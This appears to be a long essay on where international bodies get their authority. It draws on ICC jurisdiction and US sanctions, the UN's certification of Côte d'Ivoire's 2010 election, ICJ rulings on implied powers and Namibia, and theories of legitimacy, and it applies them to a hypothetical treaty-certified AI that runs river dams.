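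In November 2024 the court issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. The judges relied on the membership of Palestine, which joined the court in 2015. Israel says Palestine is not a state and so could not join. It also argues that Palestinian leaders had no power to prosecute Israelis that they could delegate to the court, because the Oslo accords of the 1990s left that power to Israel. The court's defenders reply that the Palestinians had the power and only agreed not to use it. Biden called these warrants outrageous.

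The court has no police, so its warrants work only if members are willing to carry them out. Mongolia, a member that buys nearly all its fuel from Russia, gave Putin a ceremonial welcome in September 2024. Hungary hosted Netanyahu in April 2025 and announced during the visit that it was leaving the court. The judges found that both countries had broken their duty to arrest the visiting leader.

Hungary then changed its government. Newsday reported that the new parliament voted by 133 to 37 to stay in the court, and Hungary cancelled its withdrawal on 29 May 2026, four days before it would have taken effect. Brussels Signal's *Hungary to stay in International Criminal Court reversing Orban era exit* (2026) reported that the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, indicated that Hungary would now act on warrants against anyone, including Netanyahu, whom he had nonetheless invited to Budapest.

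Still, the warrants can limit where a leader travels, even if his state never joined the court and ignores it. Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa, where the government would have had to choose between arresting him and breaking the treaty.

### Sanctions and withdrawals

The United States has actively opposed the court. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who help the court investigate Americans or citizens of American allies. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Sanctions the International Criminal Court* (2025), stressed that the United States had never accepted the court's jurisdiction over its personnel. The government then sanctioned the chief prosecutor and a series of judges and other officials. Rubio (2025), in *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel*, accused two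 judges of pursuing Israelis "without Israel's consent". In August 2026 the government sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," said Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted in Lee's *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). A temporary licence lets most dealings with the court continue until 7 April 2027. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reported that Washington meant this period to give members time to address US concerns.

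By November, the sanctions had already led a partner organisation to pull out of a project to provide medical care to victims, delaying it by more than a year, according to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026). Members also had to move the court's annual meeting from New York to The Hague and cut it from eleven days to eight. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) attributes these changes to US sanctions on officials, including the court's president, and to the trouble some delegates and many campaigners faced entering the United States.

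Washington wants the court to try only nationals of its members, as van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, reported. That would protect Americans and Israelis, but also Russians. It would also be slow. An amendment to Article 12 takes effect one year after seven-eighths of the members have ratified it. With 125 members, that means

125 × 7/8 = 109.4

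or 110 ratifications, so sixteen members could block it by doing nothing. Even if every member ratified tomorrow, the change would come months after the American deadline. Diplomats have discussed narrower concessions, such as not prosecuting sitting heads of state, but as the meeting opened they expected no agreement.

Some members are leaving the court. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. By September 2026, Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad had announced withdrawals within a single year, according to *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026). By the end of November, that number was seven. American pressure explains only part of this. The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger accused the court of selective justice and had grown closer to Russia. Chad, however, announced its exit four days after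 an American official called and asked it to reconsider its membership.

Leaving the court takes a year, and the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed before the exit takes effect. Rodrigo Duterte, the president who took the Philippines out, is in the court's custody over killings in his campaign against drugs. This is a better exit clause than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, and a treaty on AI could copy it. If A left the river body after an accident, the body could still investigate what A's operators had done while A was a member.

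Losing access to American services might harm an AI certifier more than a court. Judges can hear witnesses without American banks or software, though less conveniently. A certifier would find it much harder to work without American computing power and models.

### Obeying a decision, bearing its effects, recognising a certificate

A government that says a foreign body has no authority over it may be refusing to obey the body's decision, to bear the decision's effects, or to recognise the certificate behind the decision as valid.

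Russia does not have to obey or recognise the court's warrant for Putin, because only members have a duty to arrest him. Sudan, another non-member, did have to obey the court, but only because the Security Council ordered it to. The warrant still affects Russia, since other countries may arrest its president on their own soil. Much of the American complaint is also about such effects, because the court could put an American soldier on trial even though it claims no power to give the US government orders.

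A non-member state would be in a similar position if an AI had authority over its citizens inside a member state. Suppose A and B's treaty lets the river AI fine anyone who pumps water without permission, and it fines a farmer from C who rents a field in A. A could have fined her itself, so it has that power to delegate. C has no orders to obey and need not recognise the AI's certificate, but it must tolerate the fine. It can still help her appeal, and it can protest if the procedure was unfair.

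If she goes home without paying, however, A can seize her pump but needs C's help to take money from her bank account in C. C would have to decide whether to recognise the AI's decision, and it could refuse, as courts often do with foreign fines.

Morris's objection is much stronger if the woman is an engineer from C's water ministry who was pumping on her government's orders. C's minister could normally settle the matter by telephoning A's minister, but not if the treaty gives the AI the final decision. The treaty should therefore let an official in A take over any case that concerns another government's official acts. That would weaken the AI's authority a little, but it would keep a dispute over a pump from becoming a dispute over whether software can judge a state.

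An AI whose decisions affect people abroad raises a different problem. When the river AI floods a town in C, C's only involvement is suffering the flood. A and B cannot justify this by delegation, because they have no power over C's territory to give the AI.

The court's reasoning about Myanmar would help C. Myanmar is not a member of the court, but its army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, which is a member. In 2018 the court's judges ruled that they had jurisdiction over the deportation because it involved crossing a border and so took place partly in Bangladesh. JURIST's *Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court Over Non-party States* (2021) noted that the decision in effect extended the court's jurisdiction over Myanmar.

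By the same logic, a flood that starts at B's dam and drowns people in C happens partly in C, so C's courts would have grounds to try the dam's operators if they had been criminally careless. If instead C's AI cut off the electricity that C sells to B, and hospital patients in B died, B could claim jurisdiction over C's operators and might delegate the case to an international body. On this territorial basis, the state where the harm occurs can claim jurisdiction, whichever state has the certified AI. The comparison with deportation is imperfect, because crossing a border is part of the definition of deportation but not of careless flooding. States also disagree about how far a harmful effect alone gives a country jurisdiction over the people who caused it.

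### Who gains when consent is bypassed

Some problems are hard to solve if every state can refuse to take part. A global public good is something that benefits everyone whether or not they help provide it, such as a stable climate. Each government would rather let the others pay. In some cases a single refusal can also spoil the result, as when one country lets a dangerous disease keep spreading. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99% chance of joining a scheme, the chance that all of them would join is

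0.99<sup>193</sup> ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty treats superintelligence as this kind of problem.

In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) studied competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. He found that treaties still depended mostly on consent, but that governments increasingly went around them by using informal bodies or acting alone, often in arrangements where a few states ranked clearly above the rest. The Financial Action Task Force, whose grey list cost poor countries so much money, is one of these informal bodies. American and European regulators also fine foreign companies for price-fixing abroad that raises prices at home, without asking the companies' governments.

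The main objection is that powerful states gain most from this. Brazil could publish its own grey list, but few banks would change their behaviour. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch*, describe the worry that informal institutions increasingly serve a few powerful states. Another reply to Krisch, *From Contract to Status*, adds that power and status already shaped formally equal treaties. Consent therefore never protected weak states as well as the rule suggests, but it at least gave them a vote or a chance to stay out.

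The Sudan referral supports the objection, since the permanent members imposed the court on Sudan while one of them obtained an exemption for its own citizens. Article 12 supports it less well, because its rule on territory is the same for an American as for a Burundian, and the court has used it against the leader of a permanent member. For an AI body, a published rule like this would be much fairer to C than letting the largest members decide which outsiders to control.

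But a fair rule does not remove the difference in power. The United States objects that the court acts without American consent, yet American sanctions threaten foreign companies that serve the court. If a Dutch bank closes the court's account next April, it will be following an American rule that the Netherlands never agreed to.

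## When the United Nations certified who had won power: Côte d'Ivoire, 2010

In December 2010 Choi Young-jin, a United Nations official from South Korea, certified that Alassane Ouattara had beaten the sitting president, Laurent Gbagbo, in the presidential election in Côte d'Ivoire, a West African country. Hours earlier, the country's Constitutional Council, the court that rules on presidential elections, had declared Gbagbo the winner. His certification of Ouattara's victory is probably the closest precedent for an international certificate of authority. Unlike the ICC's cases against nationals of outside states, it began with an invitation from the country concerned.

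### What Gbagbo had agreed to

In September 2002 part of the army tried to overthrow Gbagbo. The coup failed, but the rebels took over the north while the government kept the south. The elections of 1990, 1995 and 2000 had all ended in violent disputes, so neither side trusted the other to run the next one.

South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, mediated for the African Union. The opposition wanted the UN to organise the whole election, and Gbagbo opposed anything that infringed on Ivorian sovereignty. On 6 April 2005 Gbagbo, Ouattara and the other main leaders signed a compromise, the *Pretoria Agreement on the Peace Process in the Côte d’Ivoire* (2005). It invited the UN to take part in the work of the electoral commission and the Constitutional Council. The UN was to ensure that its mission had "an appropriate mandate and power". The agreement does not use the word "certify".

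The UN Security Council introduced certification in 2005, as Théroux-Bénoni (2012) recounts in *Lessons for UN Electoral Certification from the 2010 Disputed Presidential Poll*. In June, Resolution 1603 created a High Representative to verify every stage of the election, and in October, Resolution 1633 called this work certification. Resolution 1721, in late 2006, gave the High Representative more power to settle disputes. President Gbagbo rejected that resolution and negotiated directly with the rebels. Their agreement of March 2007 did not mention certification, and he asked the UN to limit itself to technical advice. He eventually accepted certification but still objected to the High Representative's power to arbitrate.

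Resolution 1765, adopted on 16 July 2007, largely gave him that. It abolished the post of High Representative and left arbitration to the president of Burkina Faso, who had mediated the March agreement. It gave certification to the Secretary-General's special representative, who headed the UN peacekeeping mission. Choi soon became special representative.

Gbagbo had agreed to a UN role at Pretoria and accepted certification in 2007, and in April 2008 he signed an ordinance that put certification into the electoral code. The commission had to send the certifier a copy of every tally sheet, the form on which a polling station records its votes. But it remained unclear what would happen if the certifier disagreed with the Constitutional Council, which had the constitutional task of announcing the final result.

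### The five criteria

Resolution 1765 asked Choi to certify that all stages of the election offered the guarantees needed for an open, free, fair and transparent vote. He consulted the parties and turned this into five criteria, which they welcomed in March 2008, according to Security Council Report's *Côte d’Ivoire*:

1. **Peace:** the country is secure enough before the vote for candidates and voters to take part fully.
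2. **Inclusion:** everyone eligible can vote or stand.
3. **State media:** all candidates get fair access, and the state broadcaster stays neutral.
4. **Voters' list:** the list is credible and all parties accept it.
5. **Results:** the count is transparent, and everyone either accepts the outcome or challenges it peacefully through the proper channels.

Choi would certify the voter list and the results in formal statements, and the rest only implicitly. A leaflet by the peacekeeping mission, UNOCI (2009), added that the certifier would safeguard the legitimate results "by all means at his disposal" if anyone contested them undemocratically. Unlike ICAO's auditors, he had thousands of peacekeepers.

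The Constitutional Council was clearly the proper channel for a complaint, but the fifth criterion did not cover what Choi should do if the Council itself announced a false result.

### Two winners in two days

Gbagbo led the first round on 31 October 2010 with 38% of the vote, ahead of Ouattara with 32% and Henri Konan Bédié, a former president, with 25%. Choi certified the result on 12 November. In a panel discussion transcribed in the International Peace Institute's *Côte d’Ivoire* (2011), the UN peacekeeping official Atul Khare said Gbagbo had praised that certificate. Bédié backed Ouattara for the second round.

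Voters returned to the polls on 28 November, and turnout was 81%. Two days later, two commissioners from Gbagbo's camp stopped the electoral commission's spokesman from announcing the first regional results on live television. On 2 December the commission's president announced the provisional result at a hotel under UN protection. Ouattara had 54.1% of the vote (2,483,164 votes) and Gbagbo had 45.9% (2,107,055).

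That evening the president of the Constitutional Council declared the announcement void because the commission had missed a three-day deadline. On 3 December the Council annulled the vote in several northern departments, citing serious irregularities, and declared that Gbagbo had won by 51.45% to 48.55%. It put turnout at 71%, which implies that it had thrown out more than half a million ballots.

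The Carter Center, an American organisation with observers in the country, found no serious basis for the decision. Under the electoral law, the Council could annul the whole election if irregularities had affected the outcome, but not part of it. The Council had received Gbagbo's complaints only two days earlier, too little time to examine the tally sheets properly. It also seems not to have noticed that the seven "departments" it named were really thirteen, which the commission had grouped into seven. Gbagbo had the power to appoint the Council's president and three of its six other regular members.

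Even if every complaint had been true, the law would have led to a new election. It would not have given Gbagbo another term.

### Checking 20,000 tally sheets

Choi certified Ouattara's victory the same day. His *Statement on the Certification of the Result of the Second Round* (2010) described the Council's result as having "no factual basis". He waited until 8 December to explain his methods, in a *Statement on the Second Round of the Presidential Election* (2010). He had used three:

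1. On election night, 721 UN staff phoned in the results posted at 721 polling stations that the mission had chosen beforehand.
2. On 30 November, nineteen staff reported the totals from the nineteen regional electoral commissions.
3. By the evening of 2 December, 120 trained staff working day and night in three shifts had examined all 20,000 tally sheets for signs of fraud, such as missing signatures. They had to discard some, but these came from all over the country.

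The three methods gave almost the same percentages. Even the first was good evidence. Suppose the 721 stations had been a random sample, and Ouattara's share of the vote varied from station to station with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error of his average share would then have been

30 / √721 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

His 54.1% was 4.1 points, or nearly four standard errors, above half. This is only a rough guide because the mission did not choose the stations at random, but the third method did not use a sample.

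Choi also tested Gbagbo's two main complaints. The first was that violence had kept people in the north from voting. Choi answered that national turnout had been 81% and that UN police reports showed fewer violent acts in the north than in the west. The turnout figure is weak evidence, because a national average can hide low turnout in a few districts. The second complaint was that tally sheets from the disputed departments lacked the signatures of Gbagbo's representatives. The Council had discarded all the votes from those departments. Choi excluded only the unsigned sheets, and Ouattara still won comfortably.

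Neither of Choi's statements included the vote totals from his own count. This was a mistake, because anybody who doubted him had to trust his staff. The commission had not published results by polling station either. The Carter Center studied the regional figures and found some suspicious, including turnout above 90% in one northern region. But turnout also passed 90% in some of Gbagbo's strongholds. The Center concluded that massive fraud could not explain Ouattara's lead, which came largely from voters in the south.

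### What the certificate settled

The certificate settled the matter fairly quickly abroad. On 7 December ECOWAS, the regional organisation of West African states, endorsed it and told Gbagbo to "yield power without delay", according to UN News' *Côte d'Ivoire* (2010). The Security Council negotiated for five days before agreeing on a statement, as Besheer (2010) reported in *UN Security Council Recognizes Ouattara as Ivory Coast President-Elect*. One member had questioned whether the UN should certify elections at all, according to the Associated Press (2010). The African Union recognised Ouattara on 9 December, and the UN General Assembly accepted his diplomats as the country's representatives on 23 December. *Two Governments and One Legitimacy* (2012), a study of the international response, notes that Ouattara wrote to the International Criminal Court as president on 14 December to confirm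 its jurisdiction over Côte d'Ivoire.

Recognition also affected Gbagbo's finances. He needed $100 million to $125 million a month to pay soldiers and civil servants, an American diplomat told the International Peace Institute's panel, but West Africa's regional bank had cut off his access to its accounts. The European Union and the United States also imposed sanctions.

The certificate settled much less inside the country. Gbagbo kept the army and state television, and both he and Ouattara took the presidential oath on 4 December. Two weeks later, Gbagbo's government told the UN peacekeepers to leave. Peacekeepers normally need the host government's consent, but the UN regarded Ouattara as the head of that government, and he wanted them to stay. By certifying the result, the UN had helped decide whose consent its own peacekeepers needed.

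Mediators failed to end the standoff, other governments offered Gbagbo exile, and ECOWAS threatened to use force. In March 2011 the former rebels, now Ouattara's official army, advanced south. On 30 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 1975, which reaffirmed that peacekeepers could use all necessary means to protect civilians, including from heavy weapons. UN and French helicopters attacked Gbagbo's forces in Abidjan, the largest city. Ouattara's troops captured Gbagbo on 11 April, by which time about 3,000 people had died.

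In May the Constitutional Council reversed its decision and declared Ouattara president. The ICC later tried Gbagbo over the violence and acquitted him in 2019.

### Did the UN overstep?

In *What the World Got Wrong in Côte D'Ivoire* (2011), published shortly after Gbagbo's capture, Mbeki argued that only the Constitutional Council could determine the winner and that Choi had exceeded his mandate by naming one. Mbeki wrote that Choi had thereby turned the UN from a neutral peacemaker into a party to the conflict.

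Resolution 1765 refers to the guarantees for a fair election and not to declaring a winner, which gives some support to the argument that Choi had no authority to certify the result. But counting the votes is a stage of an election, and the mission's 2009 leaflet had announced that Choi would certify the results explicitly. Gbagbo's government had eighteen months to object before the vote. Its own electoral code also gave Choi the tally sheets, which he would hardly have needed to judge whether the campaign was fair.

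UN officials replied that the Ivorians had accepted the mandate beforehand, and Khare told the panel that the parties had done so voluntarily at Pretoria. This simplifies the history, since the Security Council had expanded a vague invitation and Gbagbo had resisted for months before agreeing. It is less clear that he had agreed to let a certificate prevail over the Constitutional Council. In his first statement, Choi raised this question and answered it in one sentence, saying that the government had accepted his role. A better answer would have been that the Constitutional Council had broken the law it was supposed to apply.

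Mbeki's argument about timing is stronger. The rebels had agreed that they would disarm two months before the election, and they had not done so. Khare conceded this but replied that Gbagbo had approved the election date, which Mbeki blamed on international pressure. Peace was the first of Choi's criteria, and the country still had two armies. A strict certifier might have refused to let the vote go ahead on his authority, although another postponement would have kept Gbagbo in office, five years after his term had ended.

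Mbeki also regretted that other governments had rejected Gbagbo's offer of an international commission to verify the results. Both candidates would have had to agree in advance to accept its decision. James Jonah, a former UN official from Sierra Leone, told the panel that it was wrong to reopen the question of who had won. He added that Gbagbo's supporters had already said they would reject any finding for Ouattara by a group of African leaders then studying the crisis. Jonah may well have been right about Gbagbo, but a public recount would have been a very small effort compared with the war, and publishing the 20,000 tally sheets would have been an even smaller one.

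In August 2011 Vijay Nambiar, chief of staff to the UN Secretary-General, published a reply to Mbeki. He blamed the violence on Gbagbo's refusal to accept defeat and argued that negotiating a power-sharing deal for him would have set "a dangerous precedent for the continent", as quoted in *UN tells Mbeki he got it wrong on Ivory Coast* (2011). Kenya's rivals had made such a deal in 2008, after a disputed election led to more than 1,000 deaths. These deals have sometimes stopped the killing. Certification protects the voters' choice, but it makes a deal harder to reach because the certified winner has little reason to share power with the loser.

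Governments noticed what had happened to Gbagbo. Jonah thought some African leaders did not want to give outside powers a precedent for insisting on who had won an election. Théroux-Bénoni expected that opposition parties would find certification appealing and that leaders who wanted to keep power would avoid it. In 2011 the opposition in the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked the UN mission there to certify that year's election, but the mission replied that it had no mandate to.

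### Timor-Leste in 2007

The UN had used a different method in Timor-Leste, a Southeast Asian country that became independent in 2002. Under Resolution 1704, the Secretary-General appointed three independent experts to certify the election. They commanded no troops and visited at the end of each phase. According to ACE Project's *UN Offers Support to Timor-Leste for 2007 Elections*, the UN also gave technical help with the vote but decided against running it because local officials would have learned little.

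The experts set benchmarks and reported publicly on whether the country was meeting them. In their third report, released on 31 January 2007, months before the vote, they found that the process was not proceeding satisfactorily, with significant problems in all but one of the main areas they examined. The UN mission, UNMIT, urged the authorities to follow their recommendations (*UN urges Timorese to consider recommendations by Independent Electoral Certification Team*, 2007). After the first round of the presidential election, the experts found that the country had still not fully met some benchmarks. UNMIT pointed out that they had not considered whether this affected the result.

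With this method, officials could fix problems before the vote, and a critical report did not force the UN to choose between two presidents. In Côte d'Ivoire, Choi had to keep the peace between two sides and also decide which of them had won. Théroux-Bénoni recommended separating these jobs in future.

But the experts in Timor-Leste had an easier task than the UN had in Côte d'Ivoire. José Ramos-Horta won the presidential run-off with about 69% of the vote, and no court announced a rival result. Nobody knows whether three visiting experts could have persuaded a president who controlled an army to leave office. Khare, who headed the UN mission in Timor-Leste at the time, told the panel that the country had been stable since the election. He overstated its stability, since rebels shot and nearly killed Ramos-Horta in February 2008.

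### Confirming a choice

The right to the presidency came from the voters on 28 November, not from Choi's certificate. His staff established whom they had chosen. If the tally sheets had shown more votes for Gbagbo, Choi would have had to certify Gbagbo, even if he thought Ouattara, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, would govern far better.

An international body could do the same for an AI. Suppose A and B each held a referendum on whether the river AI should run their dams. The body could check the counts and certify that both electorates had voted yes. The AI's right to give orders would come from those votes and the laws behind them. If B's voters said no, the body would have no approval from B to certify, even if the AI had a perfect test score. It would also have none from C, where nobody has asked the voters.

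## Can an international body have more standing than its members?

The UN's certificate in Côte d'Ivoire carried weight abroad partly because people expected the UN to be fairer than either candidate's officials. Supporters of an international AI body hope for something similar: decisions that people would accept more readily than those of any one government. A sceptic can answer that a body made by governments cannot rise above them:

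1. A treaty body has no standing except what its member states give it.
2. Nobody can give what they do not have.
3. States that pool their standing do not create any that none of them had before.
4. So a treaty body's standing cannot exceed that of its members.

The rule that nobody can give what they do not have comes from property law. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle usually does not own it, even if they did not know it was stolen, because the thief had no ownership to transfer.

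But people can sometimes confer a right they don't hold themselves. A hospital board can appoint a surgeon to operate, even if nobody on the board is allowed to. People can also create new powers by acting together. If two neighbours disagree about their boundary, neither can settle it for the other, but together they can appoint a surveyor whose decision binds both. And the claim that all of an international body's authority comes from its members leaves out other possible sources, such as general rules of law, the people affected by the body's decisions, and its record of being right.

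"Standing" may also mean legal power, moral legitimacy or trusted expertise, and the argument could hold for one of these but not another.

### A murdered mediator

On 17 September 1948, gunmen from Lehi, a Jewish militant group, shot dead Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem. Bernadotte, a Swedish count, was the UN's mediator in Palestine. They also killed André Sérot, a French colonel sitting beside him. The UN wanted compensation from Israel, which controlled that part of the city. But governments usually received such claims from other governments, not from organisations, and Israel had not yet joined the UN. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring a claim.

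In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that the UN could bring a claim when people working for it were harmed. The Charter did not expressly give the UN this capacity, so the judges looked at what its work required. The UN sent people to dangerous places and could not protect them properly if 58 foreign ministries had to act together whenever somebody was hurt. The court held that an organisation has the powers stated in its founding treaty and also those essential to its duties, which lawyers call implied powers.

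The Court then had to explain why the UN's legal status applied to a non-member. It held that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, could create a body with "objective international personality", meaning that it existed in law for everyone and not only for its members. The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, and voted eleven to four that it could also claim for the victim's. Israel joined the UN a month later, and in 1950 it paid the $54,628 the UN had asked for.

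This ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea that pooling creates nothing. Sweden could normally claim only for Bernadotte, and France only for Sérot. The UN could claim for both, because its claim rested on their work, not their nationality. For the same reason, it could even claim against a victim's own country.

The river body would gain much less from it. The Court gave only one sentence of reasoning on non-members, and it relied on how many states had founded the UN. A and B are only two states, so C could reasonably refuse to treat their body as a legal person. The UN's status also did not let it make rules for Israel. The UN could only claim compensation if Israel broke a duty it already had.

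Implied powers also have limits. In 1996 the Court refused, by eleven votes to three, to tell the World Health Organization whether using nuclear weapons would be legal, because the organisation's job was health and the injuries would be the same whether or not the use was legal. A treaty that required the river body to keep dams safe might therefore imply a power to test an AI, but a power to put the AI in charge would be much harder to infer.

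### Courts created by bodies that are not courts

In 1953 the UN's Secretary-General asked the General Assembly for $179,420 to pay compensation that the UN Administrative Tribunal had awarded to staff in eleven cases. The Assembly had set up the tribunal to hear employment disputes. Most of the cases concerned Americans whom the UN had dismissed after they refused to answer a Senate committee's questions about communism. The United States did not want to pay and argued that a tribunal could not bind the Assembly that had created it.

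The International Court of Justice disagreed, by nine votes to three, in *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954). The judges accepted that the Assembly had no power to judge disputes itself, but held that the Charter let it regulate relations with staff, including by setting up a tribunal. Staff needed one because the UN was immune from lawsuits in national courts. The Assembly had made the tribunal's judgments final, and a final judgment bound the whole UN, including the Assembly. The judges pointed out that national parliaments commonly create courts that can rule against them. The Assembly could change the tribunal's rules for future cases or abolish it (as it did in 2009), but it could not ignore a judgment it disliked.

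Forty years later, Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of atrocities in prison camps, tried a similar argument. He was the first defendant at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Security Council had created without a treaty in 1993, during the war in Bosnia. His lawyers argued that the Council was an executive body with no judicial powers, and so could not create a court that had them.

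The appeal judges rejected this argument in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They agreed that the Council was not a court, but said it had not handed over any of its own powers. It had set up a court as a means of using its power to restore peace. The Charter lets the Council take measures short of armed force, and those it lists, such as cutting trade and rail links, are only examples. The judges also noted that the General Assembly had sent a peacekeeping force to the Middle East in 1956 without having any military powers.

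All five appeals judges upheld the tribunal's jurisdiction, according to the ICTY press release *Appeals Chamber Judges unanimously confirm the Tribunal's jurisdiction* (1995). Their unanimity carries less weight because a ruling for the defendant, Tadić, on this point would have abolished their own court. The trial judges had declined to consider whether the Security Council had acted lawfully in creating the tribunal. Had that decision stood, no court would have considered his challenge. An AI certifier would be more convincing if its treaty let an outside court settle disputes about its powers.

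A sceptic can accept both rulings, because the power still came indirectly from the member states, which had agreed to the Charter and have courts of their own. But acquiring power indirectly would be useful to the river body. A council of water ministers, none of whom could judge a case, could set up an independent panel with the power to suspend the AI after an accident. The ministers would then have to obey the panel even when they strongly disagreed with its decision.

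### Ending South Africa's mandate

The Court faced the sceptical argument in almost the same words in 1971. After the First World War, the League of Nations had given South Africa a mandate to govern the former German colony of South West Africa, now Namibia, for the good of its people. The League dissolved in 1946, but South Africa stayed, imposed apartheid and stopped reporting to the UN. In 1966 the General Assembly declared the mandate over, and in 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's presence illegal.

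One objection was that the League had never had the power to revoke mandates, so the UN could not have inherited it. The International Court of Justice (1971) replied that the power did not have to come from the League. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach by one side allows the other to end the agreement. That rule applied to mandates unless the League's founders had excluded it, and their silence did not exclude it. The League normally decided by unanimity, which might have given South Africa a vote on its own removal, but the Court said that revocation could not require "the consent of the wrongdoer".

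Legally, a treaty body can have standing that its members did not give it. States made the general law of treaties, but they were not acting as League members granting the League anything.

South Africa also argued that its rule benefited the inhabitants and that they wanted it, and it offered to hold a plebiscite. The judges saw no need for one. South Africa's right to govern came from the mandate, so without the mandate it had no right to govern, however well it did so. Suppose the river treaty made a valid certificate a condition of the AI's power. An operator that lost the certificate but kept the AI in charge because its flood forecasts were excellent could expect judges to reject that defense for the same reason.

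The judges voted thirteen to two that South Africa had to leave Namibia, and eleven to four that UN members must not treat its presence there as lawful. Non-members, which then included Switzerland and West Germany, had no duty under the Charter to carry out Council decisions. But South Africa's presence was illegal with respect to all states, so a non-member that bought mining rights in Namibia from South Africa could not expect the UN or its members to recognise the purchase. The judges added that non-members ought to assist the UN's action, but set out no penalty for refusing.

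The International Court of Justice held that South Africa's official acts in Namibia after 1966 were invalid, but that other countries could still accept its records of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring them would only hurt the inhabitants. A river treaty should include a similar exception. If a farmer plants rice relying on a water permit that the AI issued after losing its certificate, she should not lose the crop.

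South Africa did not leave in 1971. Namibia became independent in 1990, after a long war and an election under UN supervision.

### What would make a body legitimate

A power can be legal without being legitimate. South Africa held its mandate lawfully for 46 years, and nobody had asked the Namibians.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, defined legitimacy as the right to rule. A legitimate body may make rules and press others to follow them, and those others have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they like the particular rule. Someone who has agreed to a tennis club's rules has this kind of reason to wear white, even if she thinks the rule is silly.

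They denied that state consent could supply such a right, because many governments abuse their own people and so have "no legitimacy to transfer". The sceptic relies on the same rule, that no one can give what they lack, but they concluded from it that a body's legitimacy must depend on something besides consent. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy has little choice but to join the World Trade Organization, and its voters have little control over officials so many steps removed from them. The institutions needed to give everyone in the world an equal say do not exist, and neither does anything like a global public that debates common problems.

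Their own standard has three parts:

- **Consent:** democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to support the body.
- **Conduct:** the body does not persist in violating basic human rights, it provides benefits that no practical alternative would greatly improve on, and it keeps to its own procedures and goals.
- **Scrutiny:** it gives outsiders enough information to check all this, justifies its major decisions in public, and lets critics challenge its goals and the choice of whom it answers to.

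The conduct tests are not strict requirements. The more of them a body meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim.

An international body's standing depends largely on whether it allows scrutiny, because outsiders usually cannot see for themselves how well it is run. Buchanan and Keohane compared this to buying a used car, where the buyer can reasonably assume the worst if the seller will not let a mechanic look at it. They also stressed that accountability to the wrong people does not help. The World Bank has long been accountable to its largest donors, which does little for the people its projects affect.

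An AI certifier would be hard to scrutinize, because its unused test questions and the companies' models would have to stay confidential. It could publish each set of questions after using it and let outside scientists inspect the rest in confidence. Some of those scientists should come from C.

The standard may also be too lenient for an AI that gives orders. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies that seldom coerce anyone, so they did not require the strong duty to obey that philosophers often discuss in relation to states. A river AI that could fine farmers would be much closer to a state.

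Buchanan (2011), in *Reciprocal legitimation*, also challenged the view that standing passes only from citizens to states and from states to international bodies. He argued that a state's legitimacy towards its own citizens depends partly on whether it respects the human rights of people elsewhere. International bodies can help it do so, and can gain legitimacy by helping. Suppose A's government was honestly elected but opens its dam without warning and drowns villagers in C. If joining the river body makes A give warnings, A's government has a better claim to rule, and the body deserves some of the credit.

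A and the international body can give each other standing only if each has its own source of it. Otherwise the arrangement is circular, like two strangers at a bank vouching for each other. A's standing comes from its voters, and the body's comes from having inspectors who will report on A. A group of dictators and an agency they controlled would have no standing to give each other.

In *Democratic Legitimacy and International Institutions* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argued that international bodies get their legitimacy mainly from fair agreements among democratic states, whose governments can speak for their citizens and lose office over a bad treaty. He doubted that a world parliament would be fairer, partly because equal votes are fair only when people have roughly equal stakes. If A had 20 million people, B 5 million and C 2 million, A's voters could outvote everyone else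 on the river every year, even though most of the people who drowned would be from C.

The bargaining must also be fair. B's signature would mean little if A had threatened to hold back B's water until B signed. Christiano also thought that states have much less freedom to refuse when the goal is morally mandatory, such as preventing a catastrophe.

His view gives the sceptic another problem. A fair agreement between A and B can have more moral weight than a decision by either alone, because neither has imposed it on the other. But it has this weight only for A and B, because C took no part in it.

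### Is being right enough?

Joseph Raz's theory gives the strongest support to the authority of an AI whose only claim to it is that it decides well. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate for you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its instructions than by deciding for yourself. He held that its instructions should then replace your own judgement of the case rather than be weighed alongside your other reasons.

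A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose C's dam operator has to decide each morning whether to open a gate. She decides correctly on 80% of days and the AI on 95%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

AI right, operator wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

AI wrong, operator right: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

The operator and the AI disagree on 23% of days, and on those days the AI is right 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 83% of the time. If the operator follows the AI only when she agrees with it, she will be right on 80% of days, the same as without it. She does better by following it every time, unless she has information it lacks, such as that a child is standing below the gate.

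On Raz's view, the AI could therefore have some authority over her even though C never joined the treaty. This authority would come from the AI's performance rather than from any government, so the sceptical argument would not apply to it.

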